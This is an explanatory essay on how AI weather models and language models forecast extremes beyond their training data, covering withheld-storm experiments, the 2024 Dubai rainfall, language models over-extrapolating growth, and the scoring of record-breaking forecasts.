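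However, part of the failure may come from how the researchers cut the data. In the full data, some storms at 990 hPa deepen past 988 hPa in the next few hours and others don't. The cut removed the ones that deepened, including the 12 hours before they crossed 988 hPa, and kept the rest. The remaining data therefore contained a false pattern in which tropical storms stop strengthening as they approach 988 hPa. A network that learned this pattern perfectly would produce forecasts much like the ones for Lee.

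A natural weather record has the same bias, but only near its few most extreme storms. The cut in this experiment introduced the bias at an intensity with many examples, so the experiment probably exaggerates how abruptly a model trained on the real record would fail. This objection applies less to the forecasts that started from storms already below 988 hPa, though a network could extend the false pattern to stronger storms.

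### Storms missing from one ocean

The networks did much better when strong storms were missing from only one ocean. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in that ocean, from both starting times. For three of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the networks trained without strong storms there did about as well as those trained on the full data. They did worse on the other storms, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

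This was not a foregone conclusion, because the inputs implicitly reveal where a storm is. A network could have learned that Atlantic storms become violent and Pacific ones don't. (These training sets also contained many storms that deepened past 988 hPa elsewhere, so the false regularity was much weaker.)

Forecasting an unprecedented event can therefore require either extrapolation or transfer. Extrapolation means using weaker examples to forecast an event more intense than any of them. Transfer means forecasting a familiar intensity in a new place, using examples of the same mechanism elsewhere. FourCastNet could transfer but not extrapolate. Adding American rivers to the Swiss network's training data may have helped it through similar transfer.

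The model did not transfer what it learned from storms outside the tropics to strong tropical cyclones, which form by a different mechanism. Even the training set without strong tropical storms contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so the model had seen such low pressures before. But those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapor condenses. The relationship between pressure and wind also differs. Winds in the tropics get markedly stronger as pressure falls below about 1,000 hPa, whereas at higher latitudes the two are much less closely related, and very low pressure often comes with light winds.

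Sun and colleagues conclude that a network needs examples with similar dynamics. This fits the results, but they didn't test it separately. The two kinds of storm also differ in latitude, size and surroundings, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

### The Dubai storm of 2024

A storm over the United Arab Emirates on April 16, 2024 made it possible to test transfer in newer models. In *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report 144 mm of rain at Dubai Airport, about as much as normally falls there in a year and a half, and 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the wettest station. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-km-wide square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the models' training data was 33 mm.

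*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI models on this storm. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast peaks above 50 mm. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm. The Chinese model FuXi got the timing and location right, but its five-day forecast peaked at only about 25 mm.

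Dubai had not had this much rain before, but the training data included similar storms elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north that brought as much or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The wind and humidity around Dubai had each been about as high before, but never together, and the combination carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north.

To check whether GraphCast had relied on those other storms, the researchers continued its training on data that capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. The forecast for Dubai then fell to just above 30 mm. The altered model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its accuracy on 72 other dates in 2024 barely changed.

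This is good evidence for transfer, since data from other places changed the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data still contained the same powerful storms, with their rain cut off at 30 mm. The model therefore learned that such storms never bring more. Deleting the storms would have been a fairer test, but it would have required training GraphCast from scratch, which was too expensive.

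GraphCast also does badly on some extremes within its training range. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest rainfalls of this type in 2020–2023, which reached 90–100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. The Dubai rainfall seems to have been near the maximum GraphCast can forecast five days ahead.

Smoothing explains part of this. If a model forecasts a small area of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, a squared-error score penalizes it twice, for the rain that didn't fall and for the rain it missed. Spreading lighter rain over a wide area scores better. FuXi's one-day forecast for Dubai reached 44 mm, well above the local maximum in its training data. Since FuXi had the same training data for both forecasts, the low five-day figure probably reflects smoothing more than the rarity of the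 event.

### Other models and other extremes

The cyclone experiment covered one network design and one hazard. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but the experiment did not test this. Some hazards may be easier to extrapolate than cyclones. The researchers also added random noise to the inputs during training to keep long forecasts stable. Noise can blur small, intense features, though all 25 networks were trained with it.

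How a model behaves beyond its training data depends on its formula. Suppose runoff grows with the square of rainfall, and the training data include rainfall up to 10 units and runoff up to 100. At a rainfall of 20, the true runoff is 400.

- A decision tree sorts cases into groups by thresholds and predicts the average of each group. Any rainfall above the highest threshold falls into the same group, so the tree predicts a little under 100, however hard it rains. Random forests, which average many trees, are just as flat.
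- Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. If a network contains nothing else, its output is made of straight pieces, and far enough from the data it continues in a straight line. If it kept the correct slope at the edge of the data, which is 20, it would predict 100 + 20 × 10 = 300.
- Networks whose internal signals have a maximum size, like the Swiss river network, eventually level off.

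Straight-line extrapolation can be much more accurate than flat extrapolation and still be badly wrong, because the slope depends on the few cases at the edge of the data. Weather models are also harder to analyze than this, because they combine many kinds of operation and each forecast applies the network repeatedly to its own output.

Some evidence suggests that FourCastNet's design is a difficult case. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated the 2017 storm at California's Oroville Dam under a future climate. A model with FourCastNet's design and another with a related design lost almost all of the effect of the changed climate within 24 hours. In a milder test, the AI models generally showed weaker effects than a physics-based simulation.

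Nobody seems to have repeated the full cyclone experiment on a newer model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested more recent models, which produce ensembles, but withheld no storms from training. Two of them, GenCast and FGN, still underestimated cyclones' peak winds. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) find that physics-based models keep an advantage on real record-breaking weather, but *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

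The closest thing to a repetition is a rainfall study by Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They trained a model called StormGen on ten years of hourly rainfall in southeast Texas to generate many possible continuations from the start of a storm. In one test, they withheld the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017, and then generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. This share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms.

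StormGen's task was easier than the extrapolation that FourCastNet failed at, though the two look similar. The researchers told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict one from its early hours. Some of the withheld storms may also have been new only in combining a long duration with a high peak.

StormGen erred in the opposite direction from FourCastNet, predicting too much rain. Given one hour of Harvey's rain, it produced a median forecast of 268 mm over the next day for two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues caution that its storms tend to last too long and drop too much rain, and that engineers can use them as scenarios but not yet to estimate how often such storms occur.

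A model that can produce extremes of the right intensity may still produce them too often or too rarely. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, found that an AI climate emulator (a fast imitation of a climate model) produced extremes outside the range of its ERA5 training data. The real record is too short to show whether such a model produces these extremes at the right rate.

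### Supplying the missing extremes

Researchers can check the rate in a simulated climate, where they can generate as many years as they need. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) did this for week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They ran 50,000 summers in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, as a reference, and trained an AI emulator on 100 years of PlaSim's output. When they ran the emulator by itself 50,000 times, it got the frequency of heat waves wrong, even for those expected about once a decade. A hundred years of data contain several heat waves of that kind, so the emulator's errors were not just a failure to extrapolate.

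The emulator was still useful for deciding which simulations to continue. The method is a version of the staged sampling that other researchers use for rare outputs of language models:

1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations in early July.
2. At set times, use the emulator to forecast how hot each one will be in early August.
3. Duplicate the simulations with the hottest forecasts and stop some of the others.
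4. Adjust the weights to keep the probabilities correct. For example, if one simulation becomes two, each copy counts half as much.

PlaSim produces all the heat waves, so the emulator's errors can waste computing time but don't bias the estimated probabilities.

With 400 simulations, the method matched the reference for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. Four hundred ordinary simulations have less than a 1% chance of containing one that rare, and they gave accurate estimates only up to about once in 50 years. An older version of the method duplicates the simulations that are currently hottest. Its estimates levelled off beyond about once in 100 years, falsely implying an upper limit on the heat. Extreme value theory, applied to 400 ordinary simulations, gave a range that included the right answer but was up to four times as wide.

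Lancelin and colleagues estimate that their method reduces the computation needed to study events expected once in 10,000 years by a factor of more than 100. For France, the gain in the precision of the probabilities was smaller, about 25-fold for heat waves expected once in 2,500 years and 10-fold for the rarest. All of these results are for the climate simulated by PlaSim and don't show how often such heat waves would occur in the real climate.

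Researchers who want a plausible worst case, but don't need its probability, can search for one directly. Hakim and Agrawal's "Gray Swan Factory" adjusts the starting weather and keeps the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training. It uses NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned corrections. The error is large if the pressure is too high where Hurricane Sandy came ashore, and it also grows with the size of the changes to the starting weather. The method calculates which small changes would reduce the error, makes them, and repeats this 1,000 times.

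With the starting weather unchanged, the model's version of Hurricane Fiona reached 976 hPa, near Nova Scotia. The method turned it into a Sandy-like storm that reached 919 hPa, and turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into storms of 922–936 hPa. The storm's strength depends on how heavily the error measure penalizes changes to the starting weather. With a penalty five times as large, Fiona reached only 940 hPa, about the same as the real Sandy, and with no penalty it reached 896 hPa.

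Hakim and Agrawal also ran the model from 1,000 randomly altered starting states, with changes of similar average size, and none produced a storm anything like the one they had designed. This suggests the storm is very unlikely but doesn't establish its probability. The altered weather that produced the designed storm included a pool of high-altitude cold air close to the coldest on record for the date, so at least this ingredient is rare but not unheard of.

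The model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. The real Fiona had a pressure of about 930–935 hPa, but the storm in the unaltered simulation was far weaker. Versions of the model with finer grids gave the designed storm a pressure of 927–929 hPa, which is somewhat reassuring, but even these don't fully represent the core.

Artificial storms like these could fill the gap that Sun and colleagues created in the training data. Hakim and Agrawal suggest adding controlled numbers of them when training purely data-driven models, to test whether the models learn from them. A network might also learn any unrealistic cores in the artificial storms, so the test would have to include real Category 5 storms.

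## Experiments on language models forecasting growth that may break

The weather model trained without strong storms predicted that Hurricane Lee would stop strengthening just before it became much stronger. Language models can make the opposite mistake and predict that growth will continue just before it stops. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that this mistake hurts more capable models' scores more. On some long-range forecasts of fast-growing quantities, they scored worse than weaker models.

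### A strategy game as a test of forecasting

Merrill and colleagues needed long-range questions whose answers no model could have read during training, so they used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, trade and fight wars. Computer players ran every civilization. The researchers froze a game at turn 60 and wrote a report of about 350 lines, which included each civilization's treasury, territory, population and cities at five-turn intervals. A language model read the report and forecast these quantities at seven dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. The researchers then looked up what happened in the rest of the game.

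The model outputs the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each quantity. For a calibrated model, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile and 90% fall below the 90th. The researchers join the five points into a full distribution and score it with the CRPS.

In a game report included in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), the treasury of a civilization called the Komi roughly doubled, from 132 gold at turn 35 to 261 at turn 60. If it kept doubling every 25 turns, it would reach about 88,000 by turn 270, whereas the benchmark's designers scale the scores using a treasury range of 2,000. In 91% of games, the treasury had fallen by more than 40% from its peak by the forecast date. At the last two dates, about half of the treasuries ended below the model's 10th percentile.

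Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard benchmarks into one number. Their 28 models scored from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). They ranked the models by this index and by forecast quality, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is +1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

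The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The 95% interval for the 210-turn correlation is −0.72 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero. Some of the 28 models are near-duplicates, but when the researchers kept only one model from each of 16 release families, the 210-turn correlation was negative in all 10,000 random selections.

The result depends a good deal on the treasuries. At the longest range, the correlation was −0.46 for treasury and −0.36 for territory, but only −0.12 for population and −0.10 for the number of cities. It was slightly positive for the overall score and for the number of technologies, which can't fall in the game. For territory, population and cities together, it was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

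### What a high 90th percentile costs

We can see where the loss comes from by scoring each percentile separately with the pinball loss. If τ is the level of the percentile (0.9 for the 90th), q is the stated value and y is the outcome, the loss is

(1 − τ)(q − y) if q is too high, and τ(y − q) if q is too low

The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles. For the 90th percentile, a value that is too low costs nine times as much per unit as one that is too high. Suppose growth will either break, giving an outcome of 100, or continue, giving 1,000:

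| Stated 90th percentile | Loss if the outcome is 100 | Loss if the outcome is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 720 |

If growth has a 10% chance of continuing and a 90% chance of breaking, both forecasts have an expected loss of 81. The higher forecast is better only if growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing. So one broken trend doesn't show that a high 90th percentile was a mistake.

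However, the loss from overestimating has no limit. If a treasury never exceeds 2,000, the loss for a 90th percentile of zero is at most 1,800. The loss for a 90th percentile of 88,000 is 8,790 if the treasury ends at 100. A few extrapolations like that can outweigh many modest underestimates.

The results from the game fit this. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and the quality of the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest forecast horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The correlation for the 10th percentile stayed roughly flat. The more capable models raised their 90th percentiles to follow the growth but didn't cover the low outcomes any better.

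### Fast growth, slow growth and a crash

A strategy game has many other features that could confuse a language model, so Merrill and colleagues also generated 50 artificial epidemics from a standard equation. The number of new infections each day is

β × S × I / N

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number infected, N is the population and β is the rate of transmission. Early on, almost everyone can catch it, so infections grow by a nearly constant percentage. Later, a public-health measure cuts β by 30–70% and fewer people are left to infect, so cases peak and decline. The models saw 60 days of unlabelled numbers from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

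The correlation was −0.62. For a control series that grew linearly and then crashed, it was +0.61, and when the drop was permanent, it was +0.70. The more capable models therefore do worse when a crash follows accelerating growth, but not when it follows linear growth.

In the middle of the researchers' ranges, infections initially grow by about 26% a day. Over 210 days, that would multiply them by about 10²¹, even though the population is at most a million. Assigning even a small probability to such continued growth is enough to ruin an average score.

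Every one of the 50 epidemics broke, and the researchers did not test accelerating growth that never breaks. They argue that such a test would add little. But by the arithmetic of the pinball loss, it is the case in which high upper percentiles should pay off, so a fair overall comparison needs both cases in realistic proportions. (For these epidemics the objection is weaker, since no population could sustain that growth for 210 days.)

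Models with different index scores also differ in their makers, training data and much else. To separate the effects of size and post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained model at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Each model continued each of 100 artificial epidemics ten times, and the researchers calculated the CRPS from the ten continuations.

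| Llama 3.1 version | Trimmed mean CRPS at 210 days | Median CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 3,100 | 190 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 1.1 million | 230 |
| 405 billion, base | 67,000 | 680 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 |

(The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme scores at both ends.)

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the larger post-trained model did worst. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the typical forecast but made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics, compared with 63% in the larger model. All four versions did about equally well on straight-line growth without a crash, and they showed no clear difference when forecasting the epidemics 16 days ahead.

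An error of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ is millions of times the world's population, so anyone who knew the numbers were infections could reject such a forecast. These figures therefore exaggerate the practical danger. The comparison also covers only one family of models, and post-training combines several kinds of training that Meta doesn't release separately.

### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then gave models real data, again as unlabelled numbers.

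| Data | Number of series | Forecast range | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
| US house prices, from December 2005 | 19 metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 episodes | 12–48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 1,339 state-seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Same measles data | 1,339 state-seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
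| Recent US influenza | 50 region-seasons | All ranges together | +0.14 |

The researchers chose the first three because the growth was known to have broken. These results therefore show that the reversal can occur in real data, but not how often a user would encounter it. The measles data are better evidence of its frequency because they include every usable season before the vaccine, mild or severe.

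For influenza, the small positive correlation could be chance. Merrill and colleagues had predicted that the reversal would happen only with very fast growth, and influenza grows much more slowly than the worst measles outbreaks. A second test on historical influenza epidemics found a correlation of +0.22, but it included only seven models, so it adds little evidence.

The models might have done better if they had known what the numbers represented. For COVID-19, naming the country and the start date raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. This may be partly because the models could recall how the pandemic went, which wouldn't help with a new disease. For measles, the researchers said only that the series showed a communicable disease, without naming the disease, state or year. The correlation at 20 weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08, so general knowledge of epidemics seems to help too. Naming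 the data also raised the correlation for house prices above zero.

Naming the country and period made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked separately what was happening in each of the 12 episodes. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize Brazil's prices, but still continued the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue had little effect on forecasts of hyperinflation or COVID-19.

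The researchers set reasoning to the minimum for the artificial and real series, but more reasoning might not have helped much. When three of the most capable models forecast 300 measles series again with extended reasoning, their average errors at 16 weeks changed by less than 5%. In the game, where models used their default settings, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 that reasoned, although with so few models this could be chance.

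### Why a yes-or-no score can miss the problem

Most tests of language models as forecasters use yes-or-no questions and the Brier score. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45.

The Brier score and the CRPS can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of 100 cases and a 10% chance of 1,000, another gives an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 200, and the outcome is 100. For whether cases will exceed 150, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.04, so the first scores better. The CRPS also depends on how far the wrong values are from the outcome. It is 0.1² × 900 = 9 for the first forecaster and 0.2² × 100 = 4 for the second, so the second scores better.

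Merrill and colleagues found this reversal in the models' own forecasts. They used the five percentiles to calculate the probability that each quantity in the game would exceed its median outcome. For the four quantities that often fall, more capable models tended to do better on the Brier score (correlation of +0.50) but worse on the CRPS (−0.51).

For measles at 16 weeks, the researchers repeated the Brier score calculation at nine thresholds, from one that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded. The more capable models did better at all nine. The CRPS adds up the Brier score over every threshold, so these models' poor CRPS must come mainly from thresholds above almost all the actual outcomes. The models had put some probability on case counts far higher than nearly any that occurred.

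Merrill and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the CRPS, the logarithmic score or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Judging by their measles results, Brier scores would not reveal the problem unless some thresholds were extremely high.

How much the problem matters depends on the decision, as in Taleb's distinction between simple and complex payoffs. A health department that wants to know whether cases will exceed its hospital capacity would have done better with the more capable models, but one that orders supplies in proportion to the 90th percentile of their forecasts could have wasted a lot of money.

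The paper's subtitle, that more capable models forecast worse "when it matters most", is too broad. In the measles forecasts at 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the stated 90th percentile, when 90% should have. The forecasts were usually too low, and the more capable models came closer to 90%, as they did in the game, where the average was 61%. The researchers attribute the bad scores to routine seasons in which cases stayed far below a high 90th percentile. On average, that percentile was above the outcome in only about a fifth of the measles forecasts, so a minority of enormous overestimates must account for most of the loss. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS of more than 100,000 cases.

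### Newer models and improbable events

A second paper on the benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026), tested 24 models with index scores up to 162 and found no such reversal. The more capable models gave better numerical forecasts in Freeciv (+0.59), a simulated epidemic (+0.75) and a city simulator (+0.82).

The models were newer, but the test also changed in ways that would weaken the reversal. The Freeciv forecasts left out treasuries and went only 150 turns ahead, and the researchers scaled the scores for each kind of quantity. In the epidemic, the models knew they were forecasting a disease, received its parameters, and forecast only 20 or 40 days ahead. So the second paper shows that the reversal is not a general feature of forecasting growth, but it doesn't settle whether the newest models would still fail on the original tests. Stronger models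 have come out since.

Lee and colleagues also re-examined the measles data and describe the main failure as upper percentiles that were too low. At 20 weeks, 82% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. Language models can be overconfident about other quantities too. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) asked them to estimate how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, and the models' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39–80% of cases.

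Most models did not beat simple methods. Only seven of the 24 models forecast the simulated epidemic better than the standard epidemic equations did from the information in the report. In Freeciv, no model beat a rule that adds the changes seen in other games to the current value. The rule had an average error of 0.07, compared with 0.40 for the best model, but it had the advantage of using the later turns of those other games, which the models had not seen.

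To test forecasts of rare events, Lee and colleagues ran the city simulator 1,000 times from each starting point and counted how often each event happened. This gave them 940 questions about events with a probability of 5% or less. The true probability of these events averaged 1.5%, but the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models generally overestimated by less.

Part of this apparent overestimation of rare events comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but hidden details give one a 2% chance of a disaster and the other 18%. The best forecast from the report alone is 10% for both. Only the first city's question counts as rare, and there the 10% forecast looks too high because it is five times the true chance. Still, eight of the 24 models did worse than a forecast based only on how often the same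 kind of event happened in other cities.

In Freeciv, the models' average forecasts for rare events were 13–34%, while the true average was 2%. For events that were almost certain to happen, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

The forecasts for rare events also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. In the city simulator, eight models had more than twice the excess logarithmic penalty when they answered one question at a time as when they answered 50 together. The instructions used 0.65 as an example of how to write a probability, and GPT-5 Mini gave exactly 0.65 for about a quarter of the questions it answered one at a time.

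## The operational record on record-breaking weather

Weather breaks records somewhere all the time, so researchers can also check whether AI weather models fail on extremes without removing any from the training data. Several groups did this in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions, partly from the same forecasts.

### The records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. They divided the world's land, without Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017, and then checked twice a day whether the weather of 2020 went beyond them. They counted 162,751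 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records make up about one case in 1,100. (One heat wave can break the record in hundreds of neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events.)

None of the three AI models existed in 2020, so their forecasts were made retrospectively. The forecasts come from a public archive of runs that start from that year's weather data.

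The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all cases, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every range, with its largest lead in the first few days. The AI models also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, mainly because their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says that the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" near the extremes in their training data. Zhang infers this ceiling from the pattern of errors, whereas the Swiss river network's ceiling followed from its weights.

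The results for 2018 were similar, and HRES outperformed the AI models in most seasons and climate zones. Zhang and colleagues also note that the AI models had an advantage because their starting data included observations made up to nine hours after the forecast's starting time, compared with three hours for HRES. They expected AI ensembles to have the same trouble with records because those ensembles learn from the same past weather.

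### The heat records of 2022

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They compared ensemble forecasts for 2022 up to five days ahead, again counting a heat record as a temperature above the local maximum for 1979–2017. The AI ensembles came from two Google models, WeatherNext2 (also known as FGN) and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast). The physics-based ensemble was ECMWF's, which has 50 runs. Weather services usually correct such an ensemble statistically before using it, so the researchers also tested a version with a correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

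| Ensemble | Heat records above every run | Brier skill for records, 3 days ahead | Actual records per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 0% (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

Brier skill is the percentage by which an ensemble's average Brier score improves on that of the physics-based ensemble.

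The last column gives one half of a test of tail calibration, which checks whether a forecaster's probabilities for extremes are reliable. The researchers add up the probabilities that an ensemble gave to a record and compare the total with the number of records that occurred. For every 100 records that the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, 148 occurred. The other half checks the distribution that each forecast implies for how far the temperature will exceed the record, if it does. For a calibrated ensemble, a tenth of the actual margins fall in the lowest tenth of that distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. Both AI ensembles stayed within 2 percentage points of this ideal.

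London broke its temperature record on July 19, 2022. Even 12 hours ahead, all 50 physics-based runs were too cool, while the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. The AI ensembles were not always better calibrated. For Brussels, they first forecast too much heat and corrected this closer to the date.

WeatherNext2's Brier skill was nearly the same for record temperatures (24%) as for temperatures in the top tenth for the place and month (23%). If the model's forecasts were capped just above the old record, its skill should have been lower for records. However, this evidence covers only one year and one variable, and temperature is smoother and easier to forecast than wind or rain.

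### Forecasts of the mean

Suppose there is a 10% chance that tomorrow will reach 45°C and a 90% chance that it will reach 35°C. Developers usually train single-forecast AI models to minimize squared error. A forecast of the mean, 36°C, has the lowest expected squared error, at 9, compared with 10 for a forecast of 35°C and 90 for a forecast of 45°C. If the day reaches 45°C, the forecast is 9 degrees too low, even though the model used the correct probabilities. If the hot outcome were 50°C instead, the mean would be 36.5°C and the forecast would be 13.5 degrees too low. The error can therefore grow without limit as the extreme gets larger.

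Wessel and colleagues argue that this makes a comparison with HRES unfair. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can produce 45°C on such a day, but a forecast of the mean can't. *Beyond the record* makes much the same argument.

The argument explains why the AI models forecast too few records and why those forecasts were too mild, but not why HRES was more accurate on the records. A single run of a perfect physics-based model would pick one of the two outcomes at random, with the correct probabilities. On the days that reach 45°C, nine out of ten such runs would still have predicted 35°C, giving an average squared error of 90, compared with 81 for the constant forecast of 36°C. An ideal single simulation would thus do slightly worse than an ideal mean, even on the hot days.

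So HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about the extremes, a general warm bias, or an easier test. In 2022, according to Wessel and colleagues, HRES was above the mean of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random ensemble run would be above it only about half the time. HRES has a finer grid than the ensemble had that year, which could have given it better information, but a general warm bias would produce the same result.

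### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the occasions when an extreme event occurred rewards exaggeration. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that the public usually does exactly this. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not having warned the public. (The scientists won their appeal.)

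Lerch and colleagues showed the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to that forecaster's correct mean. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the well-informed forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

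Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in two ways. First, they shifted the forecasts up or down to allow for mildness, then compared how many false alarms each model raised for a given share of records caught. HRES raised fewer. Second, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping only those in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record. A forecaster can't gain by exaggerating in this test, because each false alarm adds a case with a large error. HRES again did better, though on a much smaller set of cases that left out every record that only one of the two had forecast.

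HRES's lead was largest in forecasts made a day or two ahead, which also counts against the dilemma as a full explanation. In the simulations, exaggeration stopped improving scores once outcomes became predictable enough. Weather is most predictable a day or two ahead, so the dilemma should have distorted the comparison least at that range.

The most striking figure for the AI ensembles, the share of heat records above every run (39–45% against 9–17%), has the same weakness because it leaves out all the days without a record. The corrected physics-based ensemble had the lowest share, partly because it forecast too many records. Only 72 occurred for every 100 it forecast. The Brier skill and the number of records per forecast are better evidence because they cover every day.

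### Scores that focus on the tail

We can't fix the problem by giving extreme outcomes more weight in an ordinary score. As Lerch and colleagues explain, this makes the score improper, because it rewards inflated probabilities, just as extra weight on rare cases does in training. The threshold-weighted CRPS instead applies the weight to the thresholds over which the CRPS adds up its errors. If only temperatures above t matter, it is

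∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx, from x = t upwards

with F and O as in the ordinary CRPS. Every day still counts, including days when nothing extreme happened. For the day with a 10% chance of 45°C and a threshold of 40°C, the scores are:

| Forecast | Score if it reaches 45°C | Score if it reaches 35°C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 45°C, 90% chance of 35°C | 4.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 36°C for certain | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
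| 45°C for certain | 0.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

The alarmist forecast is best on the hot days and by far the worst overall.

By this score, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext2 was 22–24% better than the physics-based ensemble at every threshold, from the top 10% of temperatures to record-breaking ones.

This way of scoring requires a distribution of outcomes, so *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) first converted each single forecast into one. It re-examined the forecasts for 2020 from the same three AI models and HRES. The distributions were based on what happened after forecasts of each size, for each model and place, on the condition that a higher forecast could never produce a lower distribution. If the day reaches 45°C on 10% of the occasions when a model outputs 36°C, the method turns "36°C"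 into the correct 10% chance of reaching 45°C.

After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on record-breaking temperature, wind, rain and air pressure at every lead time from one to ten days. Its forecasts were not extreme enough, but they evidently contained the information that a record was likely.

This is only potential skill, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same outcomes they used for scoring. A forecaster would have to fit it to earlier years, and it could then return only values that occurred in those years. If the data used to define the record include those years, every forecast gives a new record a probability of zero. The correction then has the same kind of limit that Zhang suspected in the AI models.

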